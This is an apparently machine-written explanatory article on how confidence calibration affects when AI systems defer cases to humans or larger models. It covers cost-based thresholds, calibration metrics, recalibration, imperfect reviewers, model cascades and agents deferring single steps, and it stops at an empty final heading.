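# Calibration and scarce data near the threshold where AI systems defer

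## What do deferral and calibration mean?

In machine learning, deferral means that an automated system passes a case to a person or another model instead of answering it. A system's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the share of answers given with that confidence that are actually correct. It matters for deferral because most systems defer when their confidence is below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a system that reports 0.95 confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time will keep cases it should have deferred.

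### Abstention, deferral and escalation

A company might use a language model as a support assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. The assistant abstains if it declines a question and nobody else takes it over, and it defers if it sends the question to a human agent or a larger model. Escalation is deferral to a higher authority, such as a manager who can approve refunds that the assistant is not allowed to approve.

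Researchers use "deferral" and "abstention" loosely, and an older term, the "reject option", covers both. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses "abstain" even when the case then goes to a human expert. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) defines deferral as a threshold that the application imposes on the model's finished output, and abstention as an "I don't know" option that the model has learned to pick. An application can use both.

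The same rule can work for abstaining, deferring and escalating: the system answers only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues describe another design, a filter that uses only the input to reject cases unlike anything in the training data, before the model produces an answer.

### The cost-based threshold

The standard way to place the threshold goes back to C. K. Chow. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits his 1957 paper with the optimal rule for a fixed rejection penalty. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate. "Chow's rule" usually refers to the 1970 paper.

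The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose a wrong answer costs C_e, a review costs C_r, a correct answer costs nothing, and the reviewer is always right (real reviewers are not). Let p be the chance that the system's answer is correct. Answering costs (1 − p) × C_e on average, because the system pays only when it is wrong. Deferring costs C_r whatever p is. So answering is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_e < C_r, which rearranges to p > 1 − C_r/C_e.

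When the two sides are equal, the system can either answer or defer. The rule is useful only if a review costs less than an error; otherwise the system should always answer.

Suppose a wrong answer from the support assistant costs 10 (a refund promised by mistake, an angry customer, a second conversation) and a review costs 1 (a few minutes of an agent's time). The threshold is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the assistant has a 95% chance of being right, answering costs 0.5 on average, which is less than a review, so it should answer. At 80%, answering costs 2 on average, so it should defer.

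The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, the threshold rises to 0.99, and if it costs as much as two, the threshold drops to 0.5. The threshold therefore falls in the middle range of confidence, roughly 0.3 to 0.8, only when an error costs as much as about 1.4 to 5 reviews. The same formula applies to abstention, with C_r as the cost of leaving the customer without an answer. If C_r is 3, the assistant should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.7. Hendrickx and colleagues add that, for questions with two possible answers, rejection is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error, since even a random guess is right half the time.

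To apply the rule, a system only has to determine whether its chance of being correct is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves.

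Suppose the support assistant receives 1,000 questions. It has a 97% chance of being right on each of 600 questions, 85% on each of another 240 and 60% on each of the remaining 160, and its confidence matches these figures. The table shows what happens as it answers more of the questions.

| Questions the assistant answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
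| None | 0% | 0 | undefined | 1,000 |
| Those at 0.97 | 60% | 18 | 3.0% | 580 |
| Those at 0.85 and above | 84% | 54 | 6.4% | 700 |
| All | 100% | 118 | 11.8% | 1,180 |

The threshold of 0.9 picks out the cheapest row, as it should. In this example, the assistant is right on 97% of the questions it answers, rather than 90%, because the threshold describes the least certain case worth answering and most accepted cases are well above it. A real system shows the same gap. Allahyar and colleagues report that their largest decision model, which picks one option from a list, had confidence above 0.9 in 58% of its predictions on a benchmark sample, and that 97.3% of those predictions were correct. At that threshold, its coverage is 58% and its selective risk is 2.7%.

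Many organisations cannot put a price on a review, so they set a target instead, such as "at most 5% errors" or "handle at least 70% of cases". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that a price and both kinds of target lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below some cut-off, rejects those above it and, where necessary, chooses at random with a set probability for cases exactly on it. With a 5% target, the support assistant would answer the 600 easy questions and a random half of the 240 at 0.85, making 36 errors in 720 answers. The total cost would be 640, which is worse than 580, so a seemingly cautious target can still send too few cases to review.

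### Calibration

Chow's p is the true chance of being correct. What the system has is its confidence, and the rule works as derived only if the two agree. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so we can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

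A finite number of cases can't test the equation at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the system is calibrated, the points follow the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence, and a system can show both in different parts of the scale. When Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for two image classifiers, the points for a small network of 1990s design lay close to the diagonal, while a much deeper modern network made fewer errors but was clearly overconfident.

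Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins b.

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, acc(b) is the accuracy in the bin and conf(b) is its average confidence. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. If the support assistant reported 0.92 confidence on the 240 questions where its true accuracy is 0.85 and was calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be 0.24 × 0.07, or about 0.017. That looks small even though the reported confidence is above the 0.9 threshold and the true accuracy is below it.

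If a system is calibrated, the cost formula can be applied directly to its confidence. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves that for a calibrated system the threshold 1 − C_r/C_e gives the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses confidence alone. There is no such guarantee without calibration, and Hendrickx and colleagues advise against applying Chow's rule to estimated confidence scores and prefer to choose the threshold from labelled data.

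### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A system can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases to defer. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of an image classifier that is right half the time and reports 0.5 on every image. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones because every image gets the same score. Another system reports 0.9 on half the images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. It is poorly calibrated, but deferring every case below 0.8 raises accuracy on the rest from 50% to 80%.

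The missing property is discrimination, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the constant system scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the overconfident one scores 0.8. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence leaves it unchanged.

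Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. According to ICLR Blogposts, however, discrimination fundamentally determines how good individual decisions can be. Which property matters more depends largely on whether the operator has labelled cases. With enough labels, an operator can find a good threshold on any score that ranks cases well, even if it is poorly calibrated. Without them, the operator has to set the threshold from the costs, which requires calibrated scores. In the second image example, an operator who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the reported confidences, which average 0.8, would accept every image and get only 50% right.

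### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top option, but a language model produces text, so someone has to construct a confidence score for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes three sources for this score: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and verbalized confidence.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score lower simply for being long, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. If the model reasons at length before answering, researchers must also decide whether to include the reasoning or score only the final answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) examines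 the effects of this choice for mathematical questions. Most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities.

Measuring agreement doesn't require such access. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answer recurs. Seven matches in ten give a score of 0.7. Repeating each question takes more computation, and ten samples give scores only in steps of 0.1, which is coarse when the threshold is 0.9. For free text, someone also has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

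Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or digits when asked, for instance, for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". It works with any model that generates text, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it changes with the phrasing of the request.

Studies disagree about which source of confidence is best calibrated, partly, it seems, because they measure it differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models on four question sets, changing only the text before each answer. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token or verbalized confidence had the lower ECE. A threshold chosen under one of these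 set-ups would be of little use under the other.

Decision models avoid some of this by returning a probability for each option on a list, but a figure labelled "confidence" can still mislead. Brom found that one commercial model, Jev, returns a rescaled figure, so that with two options a reported 0.9 corresponds to a top probability of 0.95. The cost formula applies to the top probability. For general language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none came with a calibration result.

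### Recalibration

An operator can often fix poor calibration without retraining the model. Recalibration uses labelled cases to fit a function that maps the model's raw confidence to a more accurate value. Three methods are standard.

- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores (logits) by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, so it changes how confident the model is but never which answer it picks.
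- Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters, a slope and a shift, to the raw score.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that may take any shape as long as it never goes down.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the most effective method on most of their datasets. It has only one parameter, so it is hard to overfit, but it can still fail on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the labelled cases include no wrong answers, the fit drives the temperature towards zero and confidence towards 1, which makes an overconfident system even more overconfident. One remedy they give is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that recalibration can lower the system's confidence but not raise it.

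## When does miscalibration change a deferral decision?

Miscalibration does harm only if it makes the system answer when it should defer, or defer when it should answer. Let c be the confidence a system reports for a group of answers, p the true accuracy of that group and t the threshold. The system answers if c is above t, and it should answer if p is above t. The decision is right if c and p are on the same side of t, however far apart they are.

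### The cost of being on the wrong side

Because the cost-based threshold is t = 1 − C_r/C_e, the price of a review can be written as C_e × (1 − t). Then

cost of answering − cost of deferring = C_e × (1 − p) − C_e × (1 − t) = C_e × (t − p).

Regret is the extra expected cost of the system's decision compared with the best decision available from the same confidence. If the system answers when it should have deferred, it loses C_e × (t − p) per case, and if it defers when it should have answered, it loses C_e × (p − t). So

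regret per case = C_e × |p − t| if c and p are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove the same formula for any choice between two actions when there are two possible outcomes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) applies it to language models that predict whether an action will end in a hazard.

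The table works through four cases for the support assistant, with an error costing 10, a review costing 1 and a threshold of 0.9.

| Confidence c | True accuracy p | Gap between them | The assistant | Cheaper choice | Regret per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 | answers | defer | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | answers | answer | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | defers | defer | 0 |
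| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | answers | defer | 3 |

A gap of 0.20 adds no cost here, while a gap of 0.07 adds half the cost of a review. The formula depends only on which side of the threshold c falls, not on its exact value. Answers that are right 60% of the time add an extra cost of 3 each, whether the assistant reports 0.91 or 0.99.

When the threshold is high, overconfidence can do much more harm than underconfidence. A needless deferral adds a loss of at most 1, the loss assigned to a review. Answering a case that the assistant should have deferred can lose up to 9 more than a review would, if the answer is certain to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the two maximum losses are equal.

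### Counting the cases

The regret of a whole system depends on how many cases fall on the wrong side as well as on the loss in each. Let p(c) be the true accuracy at confidence c and f(c) the density of cases at that confidence. Then

average regret = C_e × ∫ |p(c) − t| f(c) dc, taken over the values of c for which c and p(c) are on opposite sides of t.

A small calibration error on many questions can do as much damage as a large one on a few. Suppose again that the assistant reports 0.92 on the 240 questions in every 1,000 where its true accuracy is 0.85. Each of these questions adds 0.5 to the total loss, which raises it by 120, from an achievable 580 to 700. Forty questions with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.60 would also add 120.

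ECE limits this loss. If c and p lie on opposite sides of t, p is at least as close to t as it is to c, so average regret is at most C_e × ECE, provided that ECE compares confidence with accuracy at each exact confidence level. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalent bound. For the assistant, the ECE of about 0.017 allows a regret of up to 168 per 1,000 questions, and the actual figure is 120. A low ECE therefore limits regret, but the limit rises in proportion to the loss from an error, and a high ECE may cause no regret.

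In practice, ECE is a poor guide to how much recalibration will improve decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues took six pre-trained language classifiers, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, they estimated regret with the formula above, then measured how much isotonic regression improved the decisions. The estimates tracked the improvements closely (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other measures of calibration error hardly correlated with the improvements from any of the five recalibration methods tested.

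### Calibration at the threshold

If all that matters is which side of the threshold the system's confidence falls on, the system might need to be calibrated only at the threshold. Medical statisticians have worked this out for risk scores used to decide whether to treat a patient. American guidelines from 2013, for example, recommended statins for people whose estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. Treating a patient corresponds to answering instead of deferring, and the share of patients who go on to have the disease corresponds to the system's true accuracy.

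Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, measure a score's clinical utility by its net benefit, which is the share of future patients it selects for treatment minus a penalty for the healthy people it selects. The penalty reflects the harm of needless treatment. A threshold of 7.5% implies that statins help a future patient about 12 times as much as they harm someone who would have stayed well. They define a recalibration as any function of the score that never decreases as the score increases. They show that if the true event rate rises with the score, the score has the greatest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold.

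Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order and changes only where in that order treatment begins. The best place is where the event rate passes 7.5%, because that is where treatment starts to do more good than harm. If the score is calibrated at 7.5%, treatment starts there. If the event rate among people with a score of 7.5% is instead 4%, people slightly above the threshold are also getting treatment that does them more harm than good, and a recalibration that moved them below it would raise net benefit. Recalibration can help in this way only if some patients have scores close to the threshold. The support assistant has only three levels of confidence, none at the 0.9 threshold, so it can be somewhat miscalibrated at all three and still make every decision correctly.

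The condition that the event rate rises with the score guarantees that the rate crosses the threshold only once. Without this condition, calibration at the threshold doesn't ensure good decisions at other scores. An assistant might be right on 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 but on only 60% of those it gives with confidence 0.95. It is calibrated at the threshold but still loses an average of 3 per question at 0.95. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, 60% accuracy at 0.95 means at most 60% at 0.9, so anyone checking calibration at the threshold would find the problem.

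Rossellini and colleagues give an extreme example of the condition failing. In terms of deferral, suppose a system is right 75% of the time and defers when its confidence is below 0.75. It reports confidence slightly below 0.75 on every right answer and slightly above 0.75 on every wrong one. It therefore defers all its right answers and gives all its wrong ones, although its confidence is always close to its overall accuracy.

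Real models may not always meet the condition that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven open models to state their confidence in each answer on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In 5 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, AUROC was below 0.5, which is impossible if the condition holds. The lowest value was 0.468, close enough to 0.5 that chance could explain it, but an operator who sees such scores has no grounds for assuming that a check at the threshold is enough.

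Mishra and colleagues found a group for whom miscalibrated predictions of cardiovascular risk appeared to matter. Among 538 Black men in an American cohort study, the average predicted risk was 12.5% and the actual event rate was 7.1%, so the two averages fell on opposite sides of the 7.5% threshold. On a scale where 1 is perfect selection and 0 is treating nobody, the original score had an estimated net benefit of 0.175, and the best possible recalibration would have achieved about 0.36. The sample is small, and the standard error on the 0.36 estimate is 0.10. In the full cohort of 4,830 people, ordinary recalibration came close to the best net benefit that any recalibration could achieve.

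### Close calls and confident errors

Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that miscalibration which changes a decision typically matters more when the true rate is further from the threshold. Decisions near the threshold are close calls. If the assistant is right 89% of the time and the threshold is 0.9, the expected loss is 1.1 from answering and 1 from deferring, a difference few operators would notice. Regret approaches zero as the true rate p approaches the threshold t. This weakens the support that the result for risk scores seems to give to the claim that calibration matters most near the threshold.

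Small calibration errors matter even less because they also change fewer decisions. Suppose a system is overconfident by the same amount g everywhere near the threshold. The error changes the decision only for cases with confidence between t and t + g, and the average loss on those cases is C_e × g/2. If cases are spread evenly over that range with density f, average regret is C_e × f × g²/2, which grows with the square of the overconfidence. If 2% of the assistant's questions fall in each 0.01 of confidence above 0.9, total regret per 1,000 questions is 25 for an overconfidence of 0.05 and 100 for an overconfidence of 0.10.

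Confident errors can cost an operator far more than answers that are right 85% or 89% of the time. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly while stating confidence near the top of the scale. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. At the support assistant's prices, a question it answered with confidence above 0.9 would cost about 7.5 on average, against 1 for a review.

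The close-call objection concerns cases whose *true accuracy* is near the threshold. For a gap of a given size, though, the loss is greatest when *confidence* is just on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the assistant is overconfident by 0.10. At a confidence of 0.91, its true accuracy is 0.81 and the regret is 0.9. The regret falls to 0.5 at a confidence of 0.95 and to 0.1 at 0.99, where most of the gap lies above the threshold. The claim holds if gaps are about the same size along the scale. It fails if the model is much more overconfident at 0.99 than at 0.91, or if far more of its cases are at 0.99.

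Calibration can't remove a second kind of loss near the threshold, which arises because one confidence level can mix cases with very different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this mixing by the variance of those chances within a confidence level, which they call the grouping loss. Suppose the assistant reports 0.9 on a set of questions and is right on exactly 90% of them, but half are routine questions it always gets right and half are unusual ones it gets right 80% of the time. It is calibrated, and its regret is zero by the definition above because its confidence doesn't distinguish the two halves. A system that could tell them apart would defer the unusual half and save 1 on each of those questions, or 0.5 per question overall. If the two halves were instead right 80% and 60% of the time, the spread would be the same, but the system should defer every question,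 so telling the halves apart would save nothing. Perez-Lebel and colleagues find that when true accuracy at a confidence level is close to the threshold, this mixing matters more than miscalibration. Better recalibration won't help there because the system needs more information about each case. In their experiments, that information came from fine-tuning the model or training a further model on its outputs and internal features.

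### Tuning the threshold instead

Another objection is that an operator with labelled cases doesn't need calibrated confidence. Shen proves that any strictly increasing recalibration leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. If a function g always rises with confidence c, the cases with g(c) above g(0.9) are exactly those with c above 0.9. Every set of answers the operator could accept after recalibration was therefore already available at a different threshold, with the same coverage and selective risk.

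Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, as is Platt scaling with a positive slope. Isotonic regression isn't, because it fits a step function that gives neighbouring confidence levels the same value. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving fewer places to put a threshold.

The experiments fit the proof. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) applied temperature scaling to two models that label each pixel of an image. Their ECE got slightly worse, but the available deferral decisions stayed the same. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three sizes of a language model built for decisions. The largest had a higher ECE but was the best for deferral. When each model abstained on the fifth of hard decisions it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest was 92.5% for the smallest, 93.2% for the middle one and 94.7% for the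 largest.

For the support assistant, tuning means raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, which sends the 240 overconfident answers at 0.92 to review and brings the total cost back down from 700 to 580. The confidence on those answers is still 0.07 too high, but the error no longer adds to the total cost.

To choose 0.95, however, the operator had to learn that answers at 0.92 are right less than 90% of the time. Both thresholds treat questions with confidence above 0.95 or below 0.9 the same way, so only labelled questions between those values can help the operator choose. If there are 40 of them, reviewing them all costs 40 and answering them all costs 10 for each error. The higher threshold therefore costs less if the assistant got more than four wrong, which is an accuracy below 0.9. If the true accuracy in that range is 0.85, the operator should see six errors on average, but about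 one sample in eight will contain three or fewer and favour the wrong threshold.

Tuning therefore means finding the confidence at which true accuracy crosses t, which is the same estimation problem as calibrating at t. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, moving the threshold to that crossing removes all the regret from miscalibration, just as recalibrating does. They call the two approaches "equally costly" because both require an estimate of the calibrated probabilities. This slightly overstates what tuning requires, since it needs only the crossing and not the rest of the curve. A large labelled set with few cases near the crossing is therefore of little use for tuning or for calibrating at t.

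Recalibration has the advantage when costs vary. A wrong answer about a large refund might cost the company 50, which puts the threshold at 0.98, while a wrong answer about opening hours might cost 2, which puts it at 0.5. An operator with calibrated confidence can compute both thresholds from the costs, but one with an uncalibrated score has to tune each separately. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) shows, for medical treatment, how badly a single threshold can do. A planner who knows every patient's true risk but applies one threshold to patients with different stakes can have a larger worst-case regret than a planner with no risk predictions.

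Tuning the threshold can also help diagnose a failure. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* evaluates further-trained models twice, once with the threshold chosen for the original model and once with a new threshold chosen on held-out cases. Any regret that the new threshold removes came from a shift in the probabilities, while any that remains points to a problem that a single threshold can't fix, such as a worse ranking.

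### Moving the threshold without labels

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, propose a threshold for operators who expect some miscalibration but have no labels from the cases the system will face. The operator assumes that confidence is off by at most α and picks the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret across all systems and mixes of cases consistent with α. They measure regret against the best fixed threshold in hindsight.

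The simplest assumption is that confidence and accuracy differ by at most α at every confidence level. Let s be the threshold the operator uses and t the threshold the costs imply. When confidence is just above s, accuracy may be as low as s − α, and answering then loses C_e × (t − s + α). When confidence is just below s, accuracy may be as high as s + α, and deferring then loses C_e × (s + α − t). The two losses are equal when s = t, so in the middle of the scale the best policy is to keep the threshold at t, because the operator doesn't know the direction of any miscalibration.

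Near the top of the scale the balance breaks, because accuracy can't be higher than 1. A needless deferral loses at most C_e × (1 − t), the price of a review, while a wrong answer can still lose the full C_e × (t − s + α). Raising s until the two are equal gives

s = 2t − (1 − α), for t between 1 − α and 1 − α/2.

Above that range the operator should defer everything. When α is 0.15, keeping the support assistant's threshold at 0.9 risks a loss of 1.5 per case. Raising it to 0.95 reduces the worst-case loss to 1.

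Rothblum and Yona derive a second formula for an operator who knows only that ECE is at most α. It moves the threshold further, because the average error can be small even when the error at some confidence level is large. For t above 1 − α, the threshold becomes α × t/(1 − t), capped at 1. The table applies both formulas to a threshold of 0.9.

| Assumed miscalibration α | Threshold if no gap exceeds α | Threshold if ECE is at most α |
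|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold doesn't change until α exceeds 0.1, the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. Above that, it rises fast, especially under the ECE formula. A threshold of 0.6 wouldn't change under either formula until α exceeded 0.4. The method is therefore useful mainly when errors cost much more or much less than reviews.

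Rothblum and Yona tested the adjusted threshold on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicts death within six months. When they trained the model on few patients, the adjusted threshold gave better decisions than the standard one. With more training data and a large α, it was too cautious and lost much of the model's value. The formula based on the largest gap often made decisions worse, even when they used the true gap. This was because the largest gap came from the few high-risk predictions, but the formula changed the treatment of low-risk patients, for whom the model was useful. The adjustment helped most clearly with patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, which was not one of the model's inputs. The model's predictions for them were so poorly calibrated that at some thresholds doctors would have done better without it, and the ECE formula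 with an α of 0.2 effectively removed that harm.

An operator who knows something more specific about the errors may not need to move the threshold. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) study a weaker property called decision calibration. For deferral, it requires only that average confidence match accuracy among the cases the system answers, and again among the cases it defers. They prove that acting on the stated confidence is then the best worst-case policy, though another policy may do better on the actual errors. Suppose the assistant answers equal numbers of questions at 0.92, where its accuracy is 0.87, and at 0.94, where its accuracy is 0.99. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.93, so the answered cases meet the condition, but the expected loss from answering each question at 0.92 is still 0.3 higher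 than from sending it to review. An operator who knows only the averages can't tell which questions those are.

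## What changes when the person or model taking over can also be wrong?

The threshold of 1 − C_r/C_e assumes that a review always produces the right answer. Suppose instead that the recipient, the person or model that takes over the case, is right with probability h, and that its mistakes cost as much as the system's. Deferring then costs C_r + (1 − h) × C_e on average, while answering still costs (1 − p) × C_e. Answering is cheaper when

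(1 − p) × C_e < C_r + (1 − h) × C_e, which rearranges to p > h − C_r/C_e.

The threshold falls by one percentage point for every percentage point the recipient's accuracy falls short of 100%. The table applies this rule to the support assistant's 1,000 questions, where an error costs 10 and a review costs 1.

| Reviewer's accuracy h | Right threshold | Total cost at that threshold | Total cost if the threshold stays at 0.9 |
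|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 580 | 580 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 780 | 780 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 860 | 980 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 1,180 | 1,780 |

In the last row, keeping the threshold at 0.9 costs 600 more than never deferring. The assistant's confidence is perfectly calibrated throughout, so the extra cost comes entirely from the operator's wrong belief about the reviewers. Overestimating h by 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.1, just as underestimating the cost of a review would.

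Mid-range confidence also matters more when the reviewer is weak. If the reviewer is right at most 80% of the time, the deferral threshold is below 0.8 whatever the cost of deferring, whereas with a perfect reviewer it falls in the middle range only for some costs.

Reviewers can be much weaker than that. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online the same questions, covering specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and the detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human participants 49.9%. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 37.7% and the humans' to 28.4%. A confidence threshold would send these questions to review first, which would lower accuracy on them. The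 best routing rule reached 69.3% over the whole test set, but the study was far too small to confirm a gain over the model alone. The participants were not experts, and specialists might do much better on the harder science questions.

### Recipients with uneven skills

So far h has been a single number, but most recipients are better at some cases than others. Suppose the assistant has a calibrated confidence of 0.75 on two equally common kinds of question. Human agents can look up deliveries and are right about them 98% of the time, so the threshold for those questions is 0.88 and the assistant should defer. The agents are right about discontinued products only 70% of the time, so the threshold there is 0.6 and the assistant should answer. A single threshold based only on confidence would treat both kinds of question the same way and get one of the decisions wrong.

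The problem also arises in cascades, where a small model handles each case first and passes it to a larger one if its confidence is too low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule defers when the larger model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of the call. This is the rule above with C_r/C_e as the cost. Confidence alone works just as well if the larger model's advantage grows as the small model's confidence falls, as it does, for example, when the larger model is equally likely to be right on every case.

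One experiment tested this with a cascade of two image classifiers, in which a small model could pass pictures to a larger one. The small model had learned all the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The larger one had learned from every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, a rule that compared both models' confidence did hardly better than a rule that used only the small model's confidence. When it was 4% or 2%, the comparison rule was clearly more accurate, because the other rule kept sending pictures of other things to a larger model that had seen few of them.

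Comparing the two confidences means running the larger model on every case, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a very small network to use the small model's output probabilities to predict the difference. In one version, the training target was 1 where only the larger model was right, −1 where only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. These learned rules beat confidence with the dog specialist. They also beat it when some training labels were random, because they learned not to pass on cases that neither model could get right. But the rules need labelled cases that both models have answered, and they can overfit. When the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and one learned rule did well on its training data but failed on new images.

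### Training small models to hand over

Another approach changes the small model itself. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gatekeeper, a loss function for a further round of training. The loss encourages high confidence when the model's answer is right and pushes the probabilities towards a uniform spread over all options when it is wrong. A weight α sets the balance between the two.

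The deferral score is 0 when deferral is no better than random and 1 when exactly the cases the small model gets wrong are deferred. On ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions, Gatekeeper multiplied a small language model's score by about 7 and 10, respectively. These multiples are large partly because the untuned model's deferral was only slightly better than random. Prompting the model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably improve the score.

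The settings that helped deferral most also made the small model less accurate overall, because it did worse on harder cases. Rabanser and colleagues describe the method as calibration, but they measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so an operator would still have to find the threshold. They also assume that the larger model errs only where the small one does. Even if that is true, training on correct labels lowers the small model's confidence on questions that both models get wrong, where a call to the larger model is wasted.

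Agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, can defer one step at a time. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a small model propose each action and gave the step to a larger model if the proposal's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words were under the small model, was too high. They set the threshold to produce about five large-model calls per task on 100 practice tasks. Setting it this way requires a good ranking of the steps but no calibrated probabilities.

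On 400 simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when it could defer to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78.3% of the time, 2.5 points lower than with deferral, a difference small enough to be noise. When the small model could defer to another large model, Qwen3-480B, it succeeded 79.0% of the time at a cost of $15.39, while Qwen3-480B alone succeeded 79.3% of the time at a cost of $52.44. The small model deferred only about 15% of its steps. Deferring to GPT-5.2 at random moments succeeded 77.0% of the time, so about 70% of the gain over the small model alone came from calling a better model at all, and the rest came from choosing when to call it.

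In a second environment, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, deferral reached 95.0% and GPT-5.2 alone 99.0%. Timing may explain part of such a gap. Some steps can't be undone, so a larger model that takes over late may have to start from a position it would never have got into. Its chance of success depends on the small model's earlier mistakes as well as its own ability.

### Learning to defer

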